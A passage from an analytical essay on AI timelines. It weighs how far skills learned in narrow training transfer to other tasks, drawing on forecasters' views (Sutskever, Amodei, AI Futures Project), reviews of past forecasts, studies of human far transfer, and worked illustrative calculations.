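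Coverage still explains part of the result. Pretraining text includes old letters and descriptions of how people made and broke codes, and a model trained on programming can write software to try millions of keys. It can also check each key, because a wrong one usually produces nonsense. The models probably combined skills they had learned separately, much as Goudarzi and colleagues' models applied a familiar method to a different branch of mathematics.

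This transfer is useful and goes beyond repeating training examples. It gives less reason to expect success on tasks where a model cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing between two research proposals.

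## What forecasters assume about transfer and how their forecasts have fared

Tests of released models rarely separate transfer from coverage, so AI forecasters have to make assumptions about transfer. The best-known forecasters make very different ones, and some build them into their forecasting models without stating them.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued that transfer in AI models is weak in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He wanted to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and the model introduces a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

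Sutskever's main explanation starts with how developers choose RL tasks. Pretraining uses all the text there is, but developers have to decide which RL environments to build, and he thinks they often take their ideas from the tests they want to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, their scores on those tests will rise much faster than their usefulness.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme.

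The analogy is weaker than it sounds because it compares students selected for having the same score. Suppose a contest score is ability plus 10 points for every tenfold increase in practice. If two students get the same score, the one with a hundredth of the practice must be 20 points more able. That difference would explain the better career even if the other student's practice had transferred quite well. The example does support the narrower point that a high score is weaker evidence of general ability when a lot of practice went into it.

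Sutskever's better argument is about how little data people need to learn new skills. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have supplied the eyesight for that, but it can hardly have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, which people also learn from far less data than models need. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and he thinks researchers can find an equivalent for machines. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. On this view, the date of broadly capable AI depends on when researchers make that discovery, and trends in benchmark scores are a poor guide to it.

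Patel saw two ways for developers to respond. They could keep adding environments until training covers good judgement as well as contest problems, or they could look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Patel raised the question with Dario Amodei in the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. He paraphrased an objection that he loosely attributed to the RL pioneer Rich Sutton: a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. Patel could not see why companies were paying for so many of these environments if models can already learn on the fly, or soon will.

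Amodei replied that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. He compared them to the text used to train two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that fiction barely improved its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects, and it did generalise. Given an unfamiliar list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it could roughly continue the pattern. Amodei thinks RL is repeating this step, as training began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and then spread to many other tasks.

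He accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but he doubts that it matters. He thinks pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so comparing it with one person's schooling is misleading. He also points out that a trained model adapts well to new material within a long prompt.

Amodei's forecast includes a rough probability that the transfer assumption is wrong. He gives a 90 percent chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. About half of the remaining 10 percent is for disasters such as a war that destroys chip factories. Most of the other half is for the chance that models never fully master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but put that risk at 40 percent would put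 the chance of a "country of geniuses" at about 55 percent.

Amodei says he is so confident partly because Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but he gave no measurements in the interview. The comparison with GPT-2 is also less helpful than it looks, because GPT-2 improved partly through web text that covers law, cookery and medicine directly, whereas RL tasks come mostly from work that a program or a panel of graders can score. Experiments with many environments support his view for new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but provide much less evidence about other tasks.

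### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they think this makes automation look closer than it is. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

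Kapoor and colleagues make two claims that forecasters should keep separate. The first is that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to long and messy ones. The second is that people and organisations change slowly, so even a very capable model takes years to alter medicine or law. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI found it. If the claim about transfer turned out to be wrong, they would still expect a slow transformation, so weak economic effects are poor evidence for weak transfer.

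### Where transfer enters a timeline model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes one of the most detailed models of AI timelines. Some of its members had earlier written *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario named after the year they thought most likely, although their median dates were later. The model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) goes through several milestones, of which these matter most here:

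- an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff;
- a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in research taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments and learn from them;
- a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work and could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States.

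Forecasting the coding milestone requires hardly any transfer, because the model forecasts coding from data on coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers were working twice as fast in August 2026, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in spring 2028.

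The later milestones depend on transfer much more. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Coding ability and research taste both rise with this one quantity, and better research then makes the software more efficient, so progress feeds on itself. The project's website now displays capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also gives each AI system a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the formula behind the index:

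$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and the score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. Each model has the same *C* on every benchmark. As with the general factor in benchmark scores, the formula can fit past results well even if there is no transfer.

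The forecasters acknowledge this weakness, calling the step from AI research ability to general ability "very rough". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that one number determines capability "increasingly fraught". The model also assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen the timelines a little. If transfer is weak, it could lengthen them much more, because every field would need its own data.

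The model has no setting for transfer between fields, but it is easy to see what one would do. Let τ be the share of general progress that reaches a field with no training of its own:

$$C_{\text{untrained}} = C_0 + \tau\,(C - C_0)$$

Here *C*₀ is today's capability. The August update put growth at 15 index points a year. Suppose TED-AI needs another 30 points in every field. At that rate, reaching TED-AI takes two years if τ is 1, four years if τ is 0.5, and 20 years if τ is 0.1.

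Kokotajlo has a good answer to this. Once AI has automated most AI research, he expects it to build new environments quickly and find better ways of learning, so weak transfer from coding to law might cause only a short delay. The definition of TED-AI also allows three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company, which leaves time to train on the target jobs directly. Reaching that milestone therefore depends more on how much earlier training speeds up learning the new jobs than on how much it improves initial performance.

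But this answer relies on AI becoming good at research, and research taste is hard to check. A summary in the comments on the December 2025 post, written after a long conversation with the model's developers, gives their 90 percent range for the rate of research with unlimited coding labour as 2 to 201. The model therefore gives very little information about how fast progress would be if AI became good at coding without gaining research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate research taste from software engineering, so nobody can lower the assumed transfer between them in that model.

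Early evidence on taste is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But in the TASTE experiment, models did poorly at choosing between research proposals.

Forecasters' timelines have shortened considerably in a year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was around 2030 and Lifland's was 2032. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher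 would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

To their credit, they reported that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration that large by November. But the evidence that most changed their views was about programming and AI research, and a forecast for all white-collar work also needs the rough step.

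### How recent forecasts fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts against events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress (Todd, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked.

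| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
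| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, the fields developers train models on most heavily. Forecasts about work in general were closer, and forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment. Weak transfer would produce this result, but so would slow adoption.

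The errors in the six forecasts that were too slow are also related. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. A forecaster who missed that development would have been too slow on most of these questions. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He misjudged the speed of progress, and correcting that doesn't require any view about transfer.

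Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that, at low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. The same point applies to the "growing chasm". Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, the best FrontierMath score rose by 54 percentage points and the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, rose by 39, so the gap between them widened. But the odds of success rose about 23-fold on FrontierMath and about 27-fold on the freelance index, although the freelance figure covers four more months. Measured in odds, there is little sign of a widening gap, at least for work that comes with a clear brief, though open-ended research may be different.

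Academic researchers have given much later dates for broad ability than the AI Futures Project. In a 2023 survey cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, their median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047. Defining the milestone differently moved the median to 2116. Because the first definition covers every task, its date depends on the task AI masters last, which is probably one with little training data.

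If the researchers expected everything to take twice as long as it really does, correcting for that would move 2047 to 2035. But most of the evidence for such a correction comes from forecasts of mathematics, code and the companies' revenue. Applying it to every task assumes that surprises in those fields carry over to the rest, which is the point in dispute.

### Why fast progress fits both accounts

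Forecasters who expected strong transfer can cite two years of rapid gains. But the same gains would have happened with weak transfer if developers had widened their training fast enough, and both Sutskever and Amodei say developers have been widening it. We can return to the example of 1,000 kinds of office task and compare two possible worlds after three years.

| | Strong transfer | Weak transfer, more training |
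|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task trained each year | 50 | 200 |
| Extra kinds mastered for each kind trained | 3 | 0 |
| Total mastered after three years | 600 | 600 |
| Mastered without training | 450 of 850 (53%) | 0 of 400 |

The total follows the same straight line in both worlds, but the next year could look quite different in each. If developers can't grade the remaining 400 kinds of task, progress stops in the world with weak transfer but can continue in the other. Revenue and average benchmark scores resemble the third row of the table. Only the last row distinguishes the two worlds, and outsiders don't have the data for it.

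### A field that no laboratory trains on

The positions' predictions differ most clearly for a field in which models get no specific training. Planning the restoration of old pipe organs would be a good example, since few people do it, they write little of it down, and no program can grade the result. Suppose a test of this work has α = 0.1 in the index formula, and today's best model is 20 points short of the test's difficulty, so it scores 12 percent. Two years later the index has risen by 30 points, and the score on an equally hard test in a trained field has risen from 12 to 73 percent. On the organ test, the score reaches 60 percent if τ is 0.8, but only 15 percent if τ is 0.1.

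None of these people has given a value for τ, so the predictions below are inferences from what they have said.

| Position | Prediction for organ restoration | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Close to 15%, until someone finds a better way of learning | A large rise with present methods |
| The objection Patel put to Amodei | Little change until someone builds an environment for it, then a jump | A steady rise with no such environment |
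| Amodei | Closer to 60%, provided RL keeps getting broader | Little or no rise despite much broader RL |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | A good rise on checkable parts, much less on open-ended ones | Equal rises on both |
| AI Futures model as built | About 73%, the same as trained fields | A clear lag behind trained fields |

For Kapoor and colleagues, the checkable parts of restoring a pipe organ might include calculating the length of a replacement pipe. The open-ended parts would include deciding whether to return the organ to its original state or keep a later owner's alterations.

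After the first test, the developer could give the model a few dozen worked restoration plans and test it again. Amodei's view implies that a broadly trained model would learn quickly from them, while Sutskever would expect it to need far more examples than an apprentice does. If the model scored 15 percent on the first test but then learned quickly, Sutskever would be right about immediate transfer but wrong about savings in later learning. Those savings might matter more for forecasting when AI can do most jobs, because an employer can usually supply a few dozen examples.

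## How far the findings about people apply to AI

None of the best-known forecasters has given a value for how much general progress reaches a field with no training of its own. The research on people suggests that the value is close to zero. Someone who wants to use that research to argue for later dates needs four premises:

1. Narrow training rarely improves people's performance on distant tasks.
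2. The cause lies in learning as such, so it should affect machines too.
3. Developers train AI models in much the same way as researchers trained the people in these studies.
4. AI can become broadly capable soon only if narrow training transfers far.

If all four premises are true, forecasts of broadly capable AI within a few years are probably too early, but some of the premises are much better supported than others.

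### What the human studies cover

The claim that people show little far transfer is well supported for a few weeks of practice at one activity, because trials with active control groups found almost none. It is less certain for longer or broader training, since schooling and statistics courses are partial exceptions. *Transfer learning in humans*, a review on the forum LessWrong, also finds far transfer difficult to achieve. Its best candidate methods include practising at the edge of one's ability and making many mistakes. One commenter doubted that far transfer differs from deep understanding of a subject. If the two are the same, 30 hours of chess lessons had little chance of producing far transfer, because few children understand chess deeply after that long.

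Artificial tasks may also make learners look worse than they are. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) compares two ways of testing mice. In a standard two-choice task, mice typically need 10,000 trials over several weeks and still get only about 67 percent right. Mice allowed to explore a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route to a reward within hours, after receiving it about 10 times. A claim that the mice learned 1,000 times faster in the maze rests on this comparison, though Carvalho and Lampinen accept that the two rates may not be comparable. The maze also resembled a burrow, which mice are adapted to. The n-back is at least as unnatural for people as the two-choice task is for mice, so n-back results may be weak evidence of what people carry over from ordinary work.

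### Habits that people already have

A chess course might fail to improve a child's mathematics because learning is always tied to the material studied, or because the child already has most of the general habits that chess could teach. A ten-year-old has had years of practice at concentrating, following rules and planning a few steps ahead.

Suppose that such habits can raise a test score by up to 20 points, and that a course gives learners half of the points they lack. A child who already has 19 of the points would gain half a point, which a trial would probably miss. A learner with only 5 would gain 7.5. The trials would then have found little effect because people have little left to gain, not because general habits fail to transfer.

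Small language models often resemble the second learner. Even random rewards have sometimes raised their scores, which suggests they already had useful habits they weren't using. The most capable models are probably closer to the child, because their developers have already trained them to plan and check their work. This is therefore a good reason to distrust the human results as a guide to small models, but a weaker reason to distrust them for the most capable models, which matter most to a forecast.

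### Learning something without being able to use it

There is some direct evidence of a cause that people and machines share. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) begins with experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something of no use to them at the time.

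Language models often fail to use information from training in a new task. A model that has read in training that Plato taught Aristotle may be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. If the same sentence is in its prompt, it can answer both. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training stores information in a form tied to the task at hand, and that the model later uses it only if the new task provides a suitable cue. They found similar failures in agents that had to find new goals in a maze.

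This is much like the students who remembered the fortress story but did not think of using it to treat a tumour, so it gives some support to the view that the problem lies in learning itself. However, the failure concerns particular pieces of information. Lampinen and colleagues stress that ordinary training generalises a task to new inputs, so a model that has learned to translate can translate sentences it has never seen.

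The problem may also be easier to fix in a machine. When the researchers added a memory that put relevant past experiences back into the model's context, the model did better on many of these tests. But the memory was an "oracle", meaning the researchers made sure it retrieved something relevant. In a real task, the system has to find the right experience among millions.

### The amount of practice

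The most obvious difference between AI training and the human trials is the amount of practice. In the mathematics experiment by Cheng and colleagues, each model made about 1.6 million attempts at problems. A pupil who spent five minutes on each attempt would need about 137,000 hours, or 144 years of school at 950 hours of lessons a year. We can't infer the effects of that much practice from a trial of a dozen hours.

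In the AI experiment, Qwen's mathematics scores rose a great deal, but its average on other tests hardly changed if one doubtful test is excluded. More practice therefore does not guarantee far transfer, at least for a model of that size.

Counting attempts also overstates how much the model learned. Sutskever told Patel that reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation because the attempts are long and the model learns relatively little from each one. In the simplest version, the model gets no feedback until it proposes a solution, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A pupil with a good teacher may learn more from one problem than a model does from a hundred attempts.

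### What corresponds to pretraining in a human life

Whether later training resembles a course of chess lessons depends on what came before it. Patel suggested two human counterparts to pretraining. One is the first 15 or so years of life, when people learn about the world but do little paid work. The other is the evolution, over about three billion years, of the brain each person starts with. The choice between them affects which human studies a forecaster should use.

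| Pretraining corresponds to | Later training on mathematics resembles | Closest human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | A course for someone with a broad education | Trials of chess, music and memory training |
| Evolution | A childhood spent almost entirely on mathematics | None, though years of school come closest in length |
| Something between the two | Something between a course and a childhood | Both kinds of study, with less confidence in either |
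| Nothing in human life | Nothing in human life | None |

Amodei prefers to place pretraining somewhere between childhood learning and evolution. Sutskever sees similarities to both but doubts that pretraining has a true human counterpart. He points out that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but seems to know it more deeply.

Sutskever also thinks evolution may have given people something that models do not get from text. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. A single case recalled in conversation is weak evidence that emotions help people judge how well they are doing in almost any activity. If they do, they are a built-in aid to learning with no clear equivalent in pretraining.

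The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objects to comparing AI with animals. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet and don't reproduce evolution. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel made the related point that everything evolution passes on has to fit into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it can pass on a way of learning but not much knowledge. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and can hold many facts.

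AI models also learn from far more language than people do. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for a human learner, while developers train modern models on tens of trillions of words or word fragments, at least 100,000 times as much. The paper attributes the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others. It adds that pretraining can supply some of these biases, which would make it partly a substitute for evolution.

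Researchers have tried to imitate evolution more directly:

- *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) simulated evolution and learning as separate steps. The evolved networks performed no better at first but then learned about ten times faster.
- Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, gave a language model an inherited pattern of connections and then trained it on 100 million fragments of text, about as much language as a child meets. It did as well as or better than two similar models without that inheritance.
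- *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) pretrained a model on artificial sequences, each from a newly invented "language". The model could then learn to predict real language from the text in its prompt, although it had never trained on any.

These results support Patel's distinction between inheriting knowledge and inheriting a way to learn. They also give a reason to be cautious about immediate tests, which would have missed the tenfold savings in the simulated evolution.

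But such a head start may not last. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that artificial data could help when real text was scarce. The skills gained from the artificial data disappeared when training switched to real text. Mixing the two throughout training preserved those skills but did not significantly improve the prediction of real language.

It is also unclear how much innate knowledge children need to learn a language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that models do well on tests of humanlike grammar and meaning, but not when they are trained on only as much language as a child encounters. Carvalho and Lampinen cite work in which models learned some complex grammar from that amount, including features that linguists had taken as evidence of innate knowledge. Both can be true, because a model may learn some of a language's harder rules and still know the language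 less well than a child does.

Pretraining therefore seems to give a model some of what both evolution and childhood give a person. A trial of chess lessons is a reasonable comparison for brief fine-tuning on one subject, but a poor one for months of reinforcement learning in many fields, which may change how the model learns as well as what it knows.

### Lampinen's case for rich experience

Andrew Lampinen, a Google DeepMind researcher, objects more broadly to using narrow studies. In the blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he argues that the amount and variety of a system's experience change what it learns and how it generalises. If so, results from simple tasks may not hold for learners with much richer training.

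Felix Hill and colleagues trained two models on the same instructions and tested them on the same new combinations of words. One model learned by acting in a simulated three-dimensional world, and the other by classifying screenshots from it. The model that acted in the world followed all the new instructions correctly, while the one that classified screenshots did considerably worse. The difference came from the setting, since the language was the same for both.

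In another example, Raventós and Paul trained models to predict the next value in a series after seeing a few examples of the rule behind it. Models trained on few rules treated every new series as if it followed one of those rules. Once the training included enough different rules, the models suddenly became able to work out new ones. An experiment that stopped before that point would have shown only something like memorisation, and a forecast that extended its trend would have been wrong.

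Animal studies also provide some support. Rats that grow up with more space, toys or company explore more and learn new tasks better. In reinforcement learning, agents trained on billions of simulated tasks have learned new tasks of the same general kind about as quickly as people do.

A reader of Lampinen's post replied that people in psychology experiments already have varied life experience. The reader was defending simple laboratory tests, but the point also applies to transfer. A trial of memory training measures what one more narrow activity adds to that experience, and doesn't show much about how much the experience itself contributed. Lampinen concedes that he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that acting in a simulated world improves models' performance on language-only tasks.

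His case is convincing for broad training, but it does not support the claim that training on mathematics alone will make a model good at law, because in all these examples the benefit came from more varied or more realistic experience.

### Whether people set an upper limit

The objections so far suggest that AI might transfer more than people do, but another argument suggests it might transfer less. People learn from far fewer examples than models need, which Ilievski and colleagues list among the strengths of human generalisation. If people are the better learners and still show almost no far transfer, models should show even less. The human results would then be an upper limit on how much transfer to expect from AI, and a forecaster should give them more weight.

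Sutskever's view that people learn better than models supports the first step. He adds that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

But learning from few examples is partly a result of transfer. Sutskever's teenage driver needs only ten hours of practice because teenagers already know what roads, cars and pedestrians are. On that view, people transfer a great deal from their first 17 years, and the trials didn't detect it because both groups had that experience. It would be inconsistent to cite the teenager as evidence that people generalise extremely well and the trials as evidence that they hardly transfer anything.

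A model that gets a hundredth as much transfer from each example as a person could still end up with more in total if it trains on 100,000 times as many examples and the gains keep adding up. Qwen's results after 1.6 million attempts suggest that the gains may stop adding up. The argument is therefore reasonable for a model and a person given equal practice, but it puts no firm limit on a model trained for much longer.

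### Misjudging which abilities go together

People have long experience judging one another, and they may apply the same expectations to machines. A person who can solve hard physics problems can almost certainly do arithmetic. A forecaster who expects the same of a model is relying on a pattern found in people.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured such expectations. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had done on another question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable from the wording of the questions.

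The models did not always fit the pattern. People who saw Llama-2-70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a piece of arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The model also kept track of players changing positions in one football puzzle but failed at another that was almost the same.

The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a right answer gains, a user should rely on the model only when the chance *b* of a right answer satisfies

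$$b \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The threshold is 50 percent when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99 percent when it does 99 times as much harm. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched expectations best at the lower threshold (a score of 0.569) and worst at the higher one (0.379). The best score at the higher threshold was only 0.392, so the finding that stronger models can mislead cautious users rests on a small difference. The finding also relies on a program's predictions of what people would believe.

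MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) reports that participants predicted other people's answers well but language models' answers much less well. That comparison was much smaller than the main study, with 585 pairs of questions from two subjects, high-school chemistry and logical deduction, and human answers from 15 people. The result is plausible but needs a larger test.

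In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. It was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard, but other participants expected it to be. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, these participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points for a person's chance.

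Making the AI seem human strengthened this habit. In a later experiment, participants saw the results of 60 problems and then chose whether to give the easy problems to people or to an AI, and did the same for the hard ones. People were better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers described it as a black box.

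All these models are now obsolete, and current ones make fewer elementary mistakes. But forecasters could still make the same error in reasoning, and it could lead them to overestimate or underestimate a model. A model that wins mathematics contests may seem ready to practise law, because most people that good at mathematics could learn law. A model that makes a foolish mistake may seem less capable than it is, because a person who made the same mistake would probably be bad at everything. Expecting a model's skills to be narrow only because chess players' skills are narrow is the same kind of error.

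### One model trained in every field

The weakest premise is that AI needs far transfer. A person has time to train for only one or two professions, so it matters a lot how much carries over to others, whereas a developer can train a single model in every profession for which training exists. Patel also raises the possibility that copies of a model could learn different jobs and then combine what they learned, which people cannot do.

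Teaching a model a new field is affordable because the model can be copied. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of processors, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. If teaching a model one field costs $20 million and a million copies use the skill, the cost is $20 per copy. An employer could not spread the cost of one worker's education across copies of that worker.

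Epoch AI expresses the advantage with a formula:

$$\text{output} \propto I \times T^{c}$$

*I* is the computation spent on running copies, *T* is the computation spent on training, and *c* measures how strongly extra training raises each copy's productivity. Epoch AI's estimates of *c* are around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples the output. This shows why developers can justify so much training, but the formula describes the amount of work done, not the range of tasks a model can do.

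Wider training also brings new tasks closer to what a model has already learned. Drafting a loan agreement is far transfer for a model trained only on mathematics, but near transfer for one already trained on leases, wills and employment contracts. People showed near transfer even in the memory trials.

Some work will still lie far from any training. Few developers would pay for a training environment for pipe-organ restoration, and nobody can build a good grader for some kinds of judgement. The premise that work lies far from training is false for much ordinary office work, but it may hold for the rarest tasks and the hardest to grade. Amodei's forecast depends on transfer too.

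### A worked forecast

A simple calculation shows how much the human evidence could move a date. All its inputs are invented. Suppose office work consists of 100 families of tasks, and developers can supply full training for 10 of them a year. Each trained family also supplies a fraction *t* of the training that four others need. If these savings add up and none go to waste, covering all the work takes

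$$\frac{100}{10\,(1+4t)}\ \text{years}$$

That is 10 years if *t* is 0, 7.1 if it is 0.1 and 3.3 if it is 0.5. A forecaster who thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely has a mean estimate of 5.2 years.

The forecaster then considers the human evidence. If it is relevant to AI, the forecaster gives such results a probability of 0.8 if *t* is low and 0.2 if *t* is high. If it is irrelevant, the probability is 0.5 either way. Suppose the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that learning itself causes weak transfer and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that AI training is similar enough for the results to apply. The evidence then has a 30 percent chance of being relevant. Its probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 if *t* is low, and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 if *t* is high.

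| Chance that the human evidence is relevant | Odds of low *t* to high *t* | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50:50 | 5.2 years |
| 30% | 59:41 | 5.6 years |
| 100% | 80:20 | 6.4 years |

If the research on people has a 30 percent chance of being relevant to AI, it moves the forecast about four months later. Even if it were certain to be relevant, the delay would be only about 14 months, because the calculation assumes developers can train each family directly and keeps *t* above zero. If the low value of *t* were 0 instead of 0.1, the same 30 percent chance would move the mean from 6.7 years to 7.3.

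The delay should be even shorter if the four other families closely resemble the trained one. The relevant human results would then be those on near transfer, which are better and so would favour the low value of *t* less strongly.

Evidence from AI itself could change the forecast more. Suppose the forecaster's mean is now 5.6 years, and a good experiment on a frontier model then gives a result that is four times as likely under one value of *t* as under the other. The mean falls to 4.3 years if the result favours high transfer and rises to 6.6 if it favours low transfer. Either change is about three times as large as the one from the human evidence.
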